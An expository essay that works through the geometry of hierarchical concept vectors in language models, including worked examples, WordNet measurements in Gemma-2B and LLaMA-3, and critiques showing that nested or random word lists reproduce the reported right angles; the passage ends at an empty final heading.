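The dot product of each concept vector with any word under it equals the concept vector's squared length, and its dot product with every other word is zero, so the token condition holds. Mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 1), which is orthogonal to the animal vector (2, 0, 0), as part (a) requires. The angle between animal and mammal is about 35 degrees. The dot product of mammal and bird is 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, so their cosine is 4/6, or about 0.67.

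Suppose the vocabulary contains only these four words and a context gives each a probability of 25%. Adding the animal vector to the context embedding raises the logits of the three animals by 4. Each animal then has a probability of about 33% and "car" has 0.6%, and the odds between "dog" and "robin" are still even.

Steering a parent concept must preserve the contrasts beneath it, but the definition doesn't require the reverse. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) describes the framework as also requiring that steering between bird and fish leave the probability of "animal" unchanged. The definition doesn't require this, because "is an animal" is neither subordinate to a contrast between two kinds of animal nor causally separable from it. In the example, adding bird minus mammal, (0, 0, −2), raises the logit of "robin"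 by 6 and lowers that of "dog" by 6, and the total probability of the three animals rises from 75% to 99.8%.

### A second example, in which part (a) fails

Animal can stay at (2, 0, 0) while the other vectors move. Mammal is now (1, 1, 1) and bird is (1, 1, −1), each with squared length 3. "Dog" is at (2, −0.5, 1.5), "robin" at (2, −0.5, −1.5) and "trout" at (2, −2, 0), and non-animals stay at the origin. Animal has dot product 4 with all three animal words. Mammal has dot product 3 with "dog" and zero with the other words, and bird has 3 with "robin" and zero with the others. The token condition holds exactly, so adding any of these vectors has the required effect on every pair of words.

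But the dot product of animal with mammal minus animal is 2 − 4 = −2, and the cosine is −0.58. So part (a) is false here, but part (b) still holds because bird minus mammal is (0, 0, −2).

The two examples describe the same model. Multiplying the second and third entries of each unembedding vector by 2 turns the second example into the first, and halving the same entries of each context embedding keeps all the probabilities the same. The concept vectors change because their lengths depend on the coordinates. Since both geometries give the same predictions, no argument from predictions alone can prove part (a).

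The last step of the proof also requires the concept vector to be made up of differences between words. Adding the animal vector changes the odds of "dog" against "trout" according to its dot product with $g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{trout})$, which the token condition makes zero. Part (a) is instead about its dot product with the concept vector mammal minus animal. In both examples, the differences between animal words fill the plane in which the first entry is zero, and animal is perpendicular to that plane. In the first example, mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 1), which lies in the plane and is therefore orthogonal to animal. In the second, it is (−1, 1, 1), which is outside the plane and so not orthogonal to animal.

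A causal inner product supplies this link for concepts such as male⇒female, where it makes the steering vector point the same way as "queen" minus "king". But Park, Choe and Veitch required only that causally separable concepts be orthogonal, and "is an animal" is not causally separable from "other animal"⇒mammal. The word pairs for "other animal"⇒mammal also don't share a single direction. In the first example, "dog" minus "robin" is (0, 0, 6) and "dog" minus "trout" is (0, 3, 3). The 2025 proof therefore needs an inner product that is causal in a stronger sense, which also covers subordinate concepts. Yao and colleagues prove a related general fact, that without an inner product, the only rule that converts probes into steering vectors consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates is the one that sends every probe to zero.

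### Sibling similarity and the choice of coordinates

Even the first example satisfies part (a) only for mammal and bird. If we add fish as a concept whose only word is "trout", the token condition requires its vector to be (−1.2, −2.4, 0). The dot product of animal with fish minus animal is then −6.4, so part (a) fails for fish.

A third set of coordinates for the same model fixes this. Put "dog" at (1, 0, 0), "robin" at (0, 1, 0) and "trout" at (0, 0, 1). Each concept vector is now the average of its words, so animal is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), mammal is (1, 0, 0), bird is (0, 1, 0) and fish is (0, 0, 1). Part (a) holds for all three children. Whitening would produce nearly this arrangement, up to a rotation and a common scale, if non-animal words greatly outnumbered the three animals. But part (a) also holds for a made-up category containing only "dog" and "trout", whose vector is (1/2, 0, 1/2).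 Mammal and bird are also now orthogonal, so their cosine is 0 instead of 0.67.

The loss of similarity between siblings is part of a general constraint. Suppose the children divide up all of the parent's words, and the unembedding vectors span the space. The sum of the children's vectors, each divided by its squared length, has dot product 1 with every word under the parent and 0 with every other word. The parent's vector divided by its own squared length has the same dot products, so the two are equal. Taking the dot product of both with child $i$ and applying part (a) gives

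$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\bar\ell_i^\top \bar\ell_j}{\lVert\bar\ell_j\rVert^2} = 0$$

In an exact hierarchy of this kind, a child cannot have a positive cosine with all its siblings, and if there are only two children, they must be orthogonal. Park and colleagues argue that mammal and bird should have a substantial cosine because both contain the animal vector. This ignores the parts that differ, which can cancel the shared component. Similar sibling vectors in a real model are therefore compatible with approximate versions of the theorems, but the exact theorems do not predict them in general.

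### Why siblings form a simplex

According to Proposition 9, the concept vectors of $k$ mutually exclusive attributes form a simplex with $k$ corners if the model can produce any probability distribution over those attributes, given a suitable context embedding. Park and colleagues offer this condition as one way to define a natural category, since the polytope definition also admits lists such as {dog, sandwich, running}.

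The proof starts with three attributes. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish were on one line, no movement along that line could raise the probability of fish without also changing the odds between mammal and bird. If they form a triangle, moving towards fish at a right angle to the side joining mammal and bird leaves those odds unchanged. The argument extends to more attributes by induction. It considers only movements within the flat space that the vectors span, and it assumes that if every distribution can be reached, then a single direction works from every context.

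Theorem 4 gives a shorter proof that needs neither assumption. Suppose some weighted sum of the vectors for mutually exclusive attributes is zero. Its dot product with the vector for a word that has one of those attributes must then also be zero. Every term in that dot product except the one for the word's attribute is zero, so that attribute's weight must be zero. The same holds for every attribute, so the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

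This argument requires only exact vectors and one word per attribute, not the ability to set probabilities freely. It applies equally to {dog, sandwich, running}, so a simplex is not a sign that a category is natural. The argument also limits how many mutually exclusive attributes can have exact vectors, because a space of $d$ dimensions contains at most $d$ linearly independent vectors. In Gemma-2B, the limit is 2,048. If each of the roughly 256,000 tokens counted as its own attribute, almost none of them could have an exact vector.

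### Conditions and omissions

All of these results assume exact vectors. Park and colleagues consider it unlikely that gradient descent, the procedure that trains the model, finds them. They expect the dot products of real words to scatter around $b_w$ and zero, with a spread that is small compared with $b_w$. They do not prove how far this scatter could move the child-minus-parent difference from a right angle. The inner product can matter more than scatter, since the words in the second example have no scatter and the cosine is still −0.58. Park and colleagues therefore rely on measurements with the whitened vectors, in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, to show that the right angles occur in practice.

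The premises describe what a good steering vector would do, but they don't explain why training should produce one. Nava and Wyart describe hierarchical orthogonality as a postulate made for functional reasons. In their model, which derives word vectors from how often words occur together, the orthogonality is only approximate, even without noise in the statistics.

Park and colleagues' 2026 work on a geometry that changes with the context gives a further reason to doubt that a flat geometry is enough. They found that the midpoint of the straight line between two context embeddings favours outputs that both contexts share. In a model that matches images with text, the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" made pictures of black-and-white dogs more likely than either endpoint did. A path that is straight in different coordinates gave a mixture of the two original distributions instead.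 These findings are consistent with the theorems, because adding a fixed vector still changes the odds between any two words by a constant factor. A University of Chicago dissertation, *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), presents the hierarchy result and the newer geometry as parts of one framework.

The definition of hierarchy allows several parents. For spoon, part (a) would require two right angles, one for cutlery and one for container. But attaching a simplex of children to each parent assumes a tree, in which each concept has only one parent. Words with several senses fit less well, because the theory treats a word as either having an attribute or not, whatever the context. If "bat" counts as an animal word, adding the animal vector must raise "bat" exactly as much as "dog", even in a text about baseball.

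*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* objects more broadly to identifying a concept with a list of words, because the list leaves out the properties its members share. It defines bird by attributes such as "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs". Each attribute is a direction with a threshold, and the concept is the region where vectors pass all its thresholds. A more specific concept adds attributes, and the intersection of two concepts has the attributes of both. A spoon could then lie where the regions for cutlery and container overlap, without having to be a corner of two separate simplices.

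## Measurements on WordNet in Gemma and LLaMA-3

The theorems describe what concept vectors would look like if a model had them. To test whether real models do, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma-2B and compared them with the predictions. They then repeated the noun measurements in LLaMA-3-8B. All of these measurements use only each model's unembedding matrix, so anyone who downloads the weights can repeat them without running the model on any text.

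### Collecting the words

The word list for a synset contains its own words and those of every synset below it, so "dog" is in the lists for both mammal and animal. Park and colleagues added plural nouns, other tenses of verbs and capitalised forms, because each is a separate token with its own vector. They used only tokens that begin with a space, which Gemma produces at the start of a new word. They excluded words that Gemma splits into several tokens, because these have no single unembedding vector.

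Park and colleagues included only synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. If a parent had only one remaining child, they merged the two. The threshold removes most of the specific concepts, so the measurements test the general levels of the hierarchy. The animal branch, for example, has 15 concepts, from chordate and invertebrate down to passerine (perching birds) and odd-toed ungulate, but does not include dog.

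### Estimating a concept vector

Park and colleagues next whiten the roughly 256,000 unembedding vectors, using the covariance of the whole vocabulary. They then look for a vector that nearly satisfies Theorem 4, which requires the same dot product with every word in the category and zero with all others.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a standard method for this kind of problem. It finds the direction that best separates two groups relative to the scatter within them. Park and colleagues use a variant that needs only the category's own words, because after centring the rest of the vocabulary has a mean close to zero. Let $\mu_w$ be the mean, and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance matrix, of the whitened vectors of the words in the list for concept $w$. The estimate is

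$$u_w = \frac{\Sigma_w^{\dagger}\,\mu_w}{\lVert \Sigma_w^{\dagger}\,\mu_w\rVert_2}, \qquad \bar\ell_w = (\mu_w^\top u_w)\,u_w$$

where $\dagger$ denotes a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The left-hand formula gives a direction of length one. Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions in which the category's words differ a lot from one another. The right-hand formula sets the length so that the average word in the list has a dot product with $\bar\ell_w$ equal to $\lVert\bar\ell_w\rVert^2$, as the theory requires.

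The covariance is hard to estimate from a list of 50 words because the vectors have 2,048 dimensions. The sample covariance of 50 vectors has a rank of at most 49, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 1,999 orthogonal directions. Park and colleagues therefore use the Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage estimator, which mixes the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix in proportions calculated from the data.

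The plain mean $\mu_w$ would be a simpler estimate, but Park and colleagues found that it made the dot products of individual words scatter more widely around the predicted value. An invented category of four words in two dimensions, at (1.5, 3), (0.5, 3), (1.5, −1) and (0.5, −1), shows why. The words' mean is (1, 1), and they vary much more along the second axis than along the first. If we divide each word's dot product with the mean vector by the mean vector's squared length, the four ratios are 2.25, 1.75, 0.25 and −0.25. The LDA formula gives the vector (1.06, 0.07), which points almost entirely along the first axis, and the same calculation with this vector gives 1.59, 0.65, 1.35 and 0.41. Both sets of ratios average 1, but the second set varies much less.

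LDA also did best in a different test. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* used hidden states from LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B to predict whether an animal has attributes such as "can fly". LDA directions reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 82 to 83 out of 100. A baseline built on averages scored 50 to 64, and random directions scored 45.

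### Words left out of the estimate

Park and colleagues also use the ratio in the example to test whether concept vectors exist. It should be 1 for every word in the category and 0 for every other word. Its average is 1 by construction for the words used to estimate the vector, so the researchers split each list at random, estimated the vector from 70% of the words, and calculated the ratio for the other 30%. The smallest lists had 35 words for estimation and 15 for testing.

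For most noun concepts in Gemma-2B, the ratios were close to 1 for held-out words and close to 0 for random words. Shuffling the vectors among the words reduced the held-out ratios to about 0. The held-out result is the study's best evidence that the estimated vectors capture something general about a category, because the held-out words were not used to estimate them.

However, some of the success on held-out words may come from recognising other forms of known words, because the lists contain several forms of the same word and these tend to have similar vectors. Suppose "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs" are all in the list and each independently goes into the 70% used for estimation. If one is held out, the chance that at least one of the other three is in that 70% is $1 - 0.3^3$, or about 97%. Keeping all the forms of a word on the same side of the split would remove this effect.

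### Similarity that follows WordNet distance

Park and colleagues next compared the concepts with one another using two heatmaps, one of distances in the noun hierarchy and one of cosines between concept vectors. The distance heatmap shows $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the smallest number of links between two synsets, so a parent and child have the value 0.5 and two siblings have 0.33.

The two heatmaps have the same block pattern, in which concepts from the same branch have high cosines. In the animal branch, for example, the cosines reflect both parent-child and sibling relations. The parent-child cosines are weak evidence because the word lists for a parent and its child overlap, so their estimates are partly based on the same data. Siblings mostly have different words, and their similarity disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors, so it must come from the arrangement of the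 words in the model.

The exact theorems don't require siblings to be similar, so the heatmap is better read as a finding about Gemma than as a confirmed prediction. The comparison between the two patterns is also only visual, so it doesn't measure how closely they agree.

### Right angles, and what happens without whitening

The main prediction, part (a) of Theorem 8, is that the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's is orthogonal to the parent's vector. Park and colleagues computed the cosine between that difference and the parent's vector for each noun concept that has a parent, and found values close to 0. They plotted every concept separately, so positive and negative deviations could not cancel in an average. The cosines were also close to 0 for part (d), which compares two successive steps, such as from animal to mammal and from mammal to carnivore.

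Small cosines are common in 2,048 dimensions, and nested word lists can produce them without any shared meaning. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with a random 70% of the words, drawn separately for each concept, so that the child's list was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosines stayed close to 0, unlike those computed with shuffled vectors or a randomly chosen parent.

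The right angles depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred the unembedding vectors without whitening them, the cosines for part (a) were no longer close to 0. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that whitening is the right choice among the many inner products the derivation allows, because Park and colleagues compared it only with the plain dot product.

Other measurements differ in how much they depend on whitening. Nava and Wyart found that, with or without whitening, the main directions of variation among Gemma's word vectors separate broad categories before narrow ones. But *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), which trained an SAE on the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2-2B, found whitening necessary for learning meaningful features. It also discarded about 70,000 of the 256,128 tokens as rare or meaningless. Park and colleagues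 whitened with the full vocabulary, so these tokens influenced their inner product as much as ordinary words did.

### Adding a concept vector

Park and colleagues also tested the steering behaviour that their definition requires, in which adding the vector for plant⇒animal changes the odds between animals and plants but not those between mammals and reptiles. They scaled each contrast vector $\bar\ell_W$ to length one and calculated

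$$\bar\ell_W^\top\left(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\right)$$

for all pairs of words $y_0$ and $y_1$ from the two categories. By the softmax formula, this is the change in the log-odds of $y_1$ against $y_0$ for any context. The figures below are means and standard deviations over the word pairs.

| Vector added | Change in that contrast | Contrast inside the second category | Change in it |
|---|---|---|---|
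| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The mean change in the lower-level contrasts is close to zero in all three cases.

For this test, Park and colleagues calculated the results from the unembedding vectors, without steering Gemma-2B on prompts or examining any generated text. The calculation is exact for the final layer, so running the model would give the same log-odds. But it doesn't show whether the steered model would write sensible sentences about animals, or whether Gemma-2B uses the animal direction in its own processing.

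The odds for each individual pair should also stay constant, but they change more than the averages show. When the standard deviation is 1.22, the odds for a pair one standard deviation from the mean change by a factor of more than three. The whitened vocabulary has a variance of 1 along any direction of length one, so the gap between two random tokens along it has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The standard deviations in the last column are similar, from 1.14 to 1.54, so adding the plant⇒animal vector disturbs individual mammal–reptile pairs roughly as much as one would expect from an arbitrary vector of the same length.

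Another problem is that Park and colleagues estimated these vectors from the full word lists and then tested them on the same words. Random lists can produce a similar pattern when tested this way. Whitened token vectors have an average squared length of 2,048, so the mean of 50 unrelated tokens has a squared length of about 2,048/50, or 41, and the difference between two such means has a length of about 9. Adding the unit vector in that direction would raise the log-odds between the two lists by about 9 on average. For lists of 500 words, the increase would be about 3. The contrast between two halves of the same list would hardly change, because every word contributes equally to the list's mean. This calculation uses plain means, but Park and colleagues note that their LDA vectors are similar to the means. The table is hard to interpret without the sizes of the lists, and measuring the same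 changes on held-out words would be a stronger test.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) studied 28 semantic features in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, using 301 words that people had rated on each feature. Steering along one feature also affected others, by an amount that depended on the cosine between their vectors. The study interprets this mild overlap as part of the structure of meaning, so side effects on related concepts need not be estimation errors.

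### A hand-built animal category

WordNet's subcategories of animal are unfamiliar to most people. They include chordate, invertebrate and aquatic vertebrate, but not fish or insect. For their illustrations, Park and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT-4 for lists of animal and plant words and checked them by hand. They divided the animal words into mammal, bird, fish, reptile, amphibian and insect.

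One plot shows all 256,000 or so token vectors projected into the three-dimensional space spanned by the vectors for mammal, bird and fish. The tokens of each category cluster around one corner of a triangle, most other tokens lie near the origin, and the projection of the animal vector is perpendicular to the triangle. A second plot shows the tokens projected into the space spanned by the differences between the mammal vector and the vectors for bird, fish and reptile. The four categories form a tetrahedron, with their words gathered near the corners.

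The plots illustrate the theory, but the triangle and the tetrahedron are little evidence for it, because almost any set of so few vectors would form these shapes. The tight clusters, which the theory also predicts, are more informative, but the plotted words are the same ones that Park and colleagues used to estimate the vectors. They chose the animal category because it was familiar, so it can't show how typical the pattern is. The WordNet measurements are better suited to that question.

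### Verbs, LLaMA-3 and later models

The verb hierarchy in Gemma-2B gave similar results. Most verb concepts had vectors that generalized to held-out words, the cosine heatmap resembled the hierarchy, and the cosines for parts (a) and (d) were near 0. The evidence for right angles is more limited than for nouns, because the plots cover only about 200 of the 364 verb concepts for part (a) and about 100 for part (d). WordNet's verb hierarchy is shallow, so many verb concepts probably have no parent or grandparent among those that passed the threshold.

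Park and colleagues found the same noun results in LLaMA-3-8B on a smaller set of just over 400 concepts, so the pattern is not peculiar to one company's model. The replication is weaker evidence of how the method would perform on a different task, because it used the same estimator and WordNet lists. In 2026, Nava and Wyart applied the estimator to Gemma-2B again, using 70% of each list, and also found cosines near, but not exactly, zero.

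*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang et al., 2026) is the broadest later test, covering 19 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families and 25 vision models. It uses whitened activations from every layer instead of unembedding vectors, represents each concept by the plain average of its examples, and takes the parent, child and sibling relations from WordNet.

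The average cosine was 0.72 between parent and child, and 0.00 between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference. The differences of two siblings from their parent had an average cosine of −0.30. These relations held at every layer, but not when a random concept replaced the parent. If sibling vectors have equal length, the three averages imply a cosine of about 0.37 between them, which agrees with the positive sibling similarity in Gemma's unembedding vectors.

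An average cosine of zero doesn't establish that each difference is orthogonal to the parent, though. Suppose two children are at (3, 1) and (1, 1) and the parent is their average, (2, 1). The child-minus-parent differences are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their cosines with the parent are 0.89 and −0.89. These average to 0, but neither angle is close to 90 degrees. Whenever a parent's vector is the average of its children's, the differences add up to zero, so their dot products with the parent average zero in any coordinates. Averaging also makes siblings' differences point away from each other. With four equally distinct children, the cosine between two of the differences would be −0.33, close to the measured −0.30.

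How well this explains the result depends on how much the examples of a parent concept overlap with those of its children. The distribution of the individual cosines is more informative than their mean. Shang and colleagues plotted it for two language models, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, and two vision models, MAE-Base and SigLIP-Large. In all four, the cosines were symmetric around zero, and slightly more concentrated in the vision models. But each cosine in these plots is an average over all of a model's layers, which can hide layers where the angle is far from 90 degrees.

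## Controls with random and invented categories

Averaging can produce 90-degree angles without any hierarchy. A broader objection is that almost any set of word lists would pass Park and colleagues' tests, because the vectors have thousands of dimensions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues made this argument in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, published as forum posts in 2024 and as a blog post for the ICLR conference in 2025. They call the orthogonality and polytope results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

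They first targeted the version of the work that won a prize at a 2024 workshop. In its abstract, Park and colleagues listed as a main finding that simple categories are represented as simplices. In the 2025 abstract, they claim only that categories are represented as polytopes, and the simplex result is now a conditional proposition in an appendix.

### Emotion words and nonsense words

Golechha and colleagues ran the code published by Park and colleagues, with the same settings, on two new sets of word lists. One set contains emotion words in six groups: joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other has five groups of about a hundred unrelated words each. One group begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

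Golechha and colleagues plotted the emotion words in the plane that contains the sadness vector and the vector for all emotions. The joy words clustered around zero on the sadness axis, though the researchers had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites. They conclude that a transformation that makes opposites look orthogonal is a poor tool for studying models and makes it impossible to steer in both directions.

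This result is weaker evidence than it appears. Theorem 4 predicts a dot product of zero between the sadness vector and every word outside the category, including both "bliss" and "car". A negative value for "bliss" would mean that adding the sadness vector lowers the odds of "bliss" against "car", which Park and colleagues' definition forbids. That definition is open to objection, but the plot is consistent with it. If the joy and sadness vectors are orthogonal, joy minus sadness still has a positive dot product with joy and a negative one with sadness, so adding it can steer the model toward joy and subtracting it can steer the model toward sadness. The plot also contains joy words but no joy vector, so it doesn't give the angle between the two concepts.

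The nonsense words weaken the original evidence more, because they produced the same pattern in the plane as the animal words. Their categories also formed a simplex, with words clustered near its corners.

This happens because whitened token vectors in Gemma-2B are so long that the mean of 100 unrelated ones still has a length of about 4.5. Each of the 100 words lies about 4.5 units along the direction of that mean, because its own vector contributes a hundredth of the mean. Any other token, including a nonsense word left out of the list, lies near zero, with a standard deviation of 1. "Toaster" and "penguin" end up close together along this direction, far from the rest of the vocabulary, only because the same list contains both.

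A reader of the critique made a similar point in the comments. The words listed under mammal are also listed under animal, so they had to fall on the positive side of both axes. The reader asked why anyone would expect any other picture, whether the categories were animals or nonsense.

Golechha and colleagues also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with a random matrix. The animal categories still formed polytopes and the orthogonality plot looked the same, so training can't be the cause of either result.

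### Bleggs, rubes and near-orthogonality

To explain the results, Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, in a six-dimensional space. They argue that whitening makes the six token vectors orthogonal. They then invent a hierarchy in which *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs" and *d*, *e* and *f* are "rubes". Among the bleggs, *a* is a "lant", *b* a "nant" and *c* a "blip". Theorem 8 holds even for these meaningless categories.

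The example should define the blegg vector as the average of *a*, *b* and *c*, not their sum. If the token vectors have length 1, the sum has a dot product of 1 with *a* and a squared length of 3, so the dot product of blegg with lant minus blegg is 1 − 3 = −2, and part (a) fails. The average has the length that Theorem 4 requires, and it gives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

Park and colleagues also subtract the vocabulary mean before whitening, which makes the six vectors add up to zero. The vectors therefore can't all be orthogonal, and any two have a cosine of −0.2. Part (a) still holds because *a*, *b* and *c* all have the same dot product with their average, so the average of any subset of them has that dot product too.

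Models such as Gemma-2B have far more tokens than dimensions, so their token vectors can't all be orthogonal. But Golechha and colleagues point out that random vectors are nearly orthogonal, because their cosines have a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions, or about 0.022 for Gemma-2B. They conclude that Theorem 8 should hold for invented hierarchies up to errors of about this size, and that only cosines clearly smaller than this would count as evidence.

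That threshold suits comparisons whose two sides share no concept vector, such as animal minus plant against bird minus mammal. It doesn't suit part (a), where the parent vector appears on both sides. The difference between two unrelated vectors is far from orthogonal to the one subtracted, so the near-orthogonality of unrelated vectors doesn't by itself explain the zeros that Park and colleagues found for part (a).

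Golechha and colleagues also note that an inner product can meet the definition of a causal inner product while making all different concepts orthogonal. Such an inner product exists for any set of up to 2,048 linearly independent vectors, whatever they represent, so we can't use the definition alone to tell meaningful right angles from arbitrary ones.

The argument about polytopes is that an estimated category vector will almost always be a corner of the convex hull. The hull of $k$ points has at most $k-1$ dimensions, so if $k$ is no larger than $n$, it has no volume in $n$-dimensional space and a random vector has zero probability of falling inside it. For more points than dimensions, the argument relies on a theorem by Bárány and Füredi and holds that the number of points would have to be enormous before a new vector was likely to land inside.

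Random points meet the stricter condition for a simplex just as easily, since up to 2,049 of them in 2,048 dimensions form one with probability 1.

### Why nested lists produce right angles

Park and colleagues found the real source of the zeros themselves and give a proof in an appendix. Suppose the parent's list has $N$ words, the child's list consists of $m$ of them, and all the word vectors are unrelated, with squared length $d$ and dot products of about zero with one another. Use the plain mean of each list as its concept vector. Only the $m$ shared words contribute to the dot product of the two means, so

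$$v_{\text{child}}^\top v_{\text{parent}} = \frac{m\,d}{m\,N} = \frac{d}{N}, \qquad \lVert v_{\text{parent}}\rVert^2 = \frac{N\,d}{N^2} = \frac{d}{N}$$

The child's dot product with the parent equals the parent's squared length, so the child-minus-parent difference is orthogonal to the parent. For example, with four orthogonal word vectors of length 1, the parent is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and a child made of the first two words is (½, ½, 0, 0). Their dot product is ¼, which is also the parent's squared length.

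The same algebra gives zero for part (d), which compares successive steps down the hierarchy. Set inclusion is therefore enough to produce both kinds of right angle, even when a list such as {dog, sandwich, running} is nested in a longer list of unrelated words. Park and colleagues respond that they do define hierarchy as set inclusion, but that they are interested in hierarchies of meaning. Measurements on complete word lists can't distinguish these from arbitrary nested lists.

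The algebra also gives the angle between parent and child. If the child holds a share $r$ of the parent's words, the cosine between their means is $\sqrt{r}$. When each parent has two or more non-overlapping children, the average of $\sqrt{r}$ is at most 0.71, and this limit falls as the number of children grows. Nested lists of unrelated vectors therefore can't easily account for the average cosine of 0.72 that Shang and colleagues measured in hidden layers.

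### Shuffled vectors and random parents

The 2025 version of Park and colleagues' work contains three controls. The shuffled control randomly reassigns the unembedding vectors to words. It keeps the same word lists, nesting and vectors, and changes only which vector goes with which word. On complete lists, the cosines for part (a) were also close to 0 with shuffled vectors, as the proof implies.

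The random-parent control removed the right angles, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that they are not a by-product of high dimension.

Arithmetic supports a narrower conclusion. Let $c$ and $p$ be unrelated vectors with a dot product of zero. Then

$$\cos(c - p,\; p) = \frac{-\lVert p\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert c\rVert^2 + \lVert p\rVert^2}}$$

For a random parent, this cosine is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.71, when the parent and child vectors have the same length. It is −0.45 if the parent is half as long as the child and −0.89 if it is twice as long. A large negative cosine is therefore expected for a random parent in any high-dimensional space. The control rebuts the claim that any two concepts would pass the test, because unrelated concepts fail it. But it doesn't test the effect of nested word lists, because a randomly chosen parent's list usually doesn't contain the child's words.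 On this point, Lee and colleagues are right that the contrast is largely trivial.

A zero in part (a) also depends on the vectors' lengths as much as on their directions. The ratio of the parent's length to the child's must equal the cosine between them. At a cosine of 0.72, the parent has to be 72% as long as the child, and two vectors of equal length can give a zero only if they are identical. Nested lists produce the right ratio automatically, because the mean of a longer list of unrelated vectors is shorter.

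### Independent samples of the lists

The third control, which takes a separate random 70% of each concept's words, is the most informative because a child concept's words are no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosines stayed close to 0 for real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for shuffled vectors, which Park and colleagues note is not trivial in a space with this many dimensions.

The shuffled value is what one would calculate for unrelated vectors. Measure everything in units of $d/N$. The parent's squared length is now $1/0.7$, because its sample is smaller. The child's is $1/(0.7r)$. A word contributes to the dot product of the two means only if both samples contain it, and the dot product remains 1 on average. Hence

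$$\cos = -\,\frac{\frac{1}{0.7} - 1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.7}\left(\frac{1}{0.7r} + \frac{1}{0.7} - 2\right)}}$$

The result is about −0.18 for a child with 30% of the parent's words and −0.24 for a child with half of them. The formula uses plain means, which Park and colleagues describe as similar to their LDA vectors.

Real vectors would behave differently if all words in a category had a component in common. That component would appear in the mean of any sample of those words. For a parent with 500 words, where $d/N$ is about 4, a shared component with a squared length of only 41, about 2% of a typical word's, is enough to bring the cosine from −0.18 to −0.06.

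But the lists also contain several forms of the same word, which tend to have similar vectors. If the child's sample contains "dogs" and the parent's contains "dog", the samples overlap in effect even though they share no tokens. As an extreme case, suppose every word has four forms with identical vectors, and different words have unrelated vectors. The excess over 1 is then a quarter as large, so $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ becomes about 1.11. The table compares the cosines these assumptions give.

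| Child's share of the parent's words | Unrelated vectors | Four identical forms of each word | Small component shared by the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 30% | −0.18 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 50% | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The last two columns are almost the same. The true effect is smaller because real forms of a word are similar rather than identical, and many words have fewer than four single-token forms. Still, the control doesn't show how much of the difference between −0.2 and 0 comes from the category and how much from repeated words. Sampling whole word families, with "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs" kept together, would separate the two explanations, as would a shuffled control that moved each family as a unit.

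### Hierarchy or clustering

Even if the zero comes from a component that all animal words share, it is evidence of a cluster of animal words, not of a hierarchy. If animal words shared this component but had no finer structure, we could replace the mammals with an arbitrary 30% of the animal words and get nearly the same result. Both samples would contain the component, so it would cancel in the difference, and what remained would be nearly orthogonal to the parent. Part (a) would therefore hold almost as well for the arbitrary subset as for mammals.

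Part (d) is a better test, because the middle concept has to differ from the concept above it. If mammal were an arbitrary subset of animal, mammal minus animal would contain only chance differences between samples. With independent 70% samples and each list holding 30% of the one above, the expected cosine between that difference and the next step down the hierarchy is about −0.19. With a real mammal component, the cosine moves towards 0. Park and colleagues found values close to 0 for real vectors and clearly lower ones for shuffled vectors. Apart from the possible effect of word forms, this result favours clusters within clusters over a flat collection of categories.

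Nested clusters don't require a special mechanism for hierarchy. Nava and Wyart repeated the 70% test on vectors built only from a model of how often words occur together, and again found values near 0 for true parents and values away from 0 for shuffled parents.

The choice of control determines which explanation a test can rule out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating this as a hypothesis test. One applies the same method many times to randomised versions of the model or data, for example with random weights or shuffled labels, and counts how often they match the real result. With $B$ randomised versions, the estimated p-value is

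$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised results at least as strong as the real one}}{1 + B}$$

If none of 999 randomised versions matched the real result, the estimated p-value $\hat p$ would be $(0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001$. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false positive rate under control. Park and colleagues instead plot their controls beside the real values, which makes large differences visible but doesn't measure them.

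To test for hierarchy, a suitable randomisation would keep the list of animal words fixed and reassign word families among mammal, bird and the other subcategories. Part (a) would be a poor statistic for this test because arbitrary subsets pass it. A better one is how far held-out mammal words lie along the mammal vector minus the animal vector. For arbitrary groups of animal words, the corresponding average would be about zero.

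### Which findings survive

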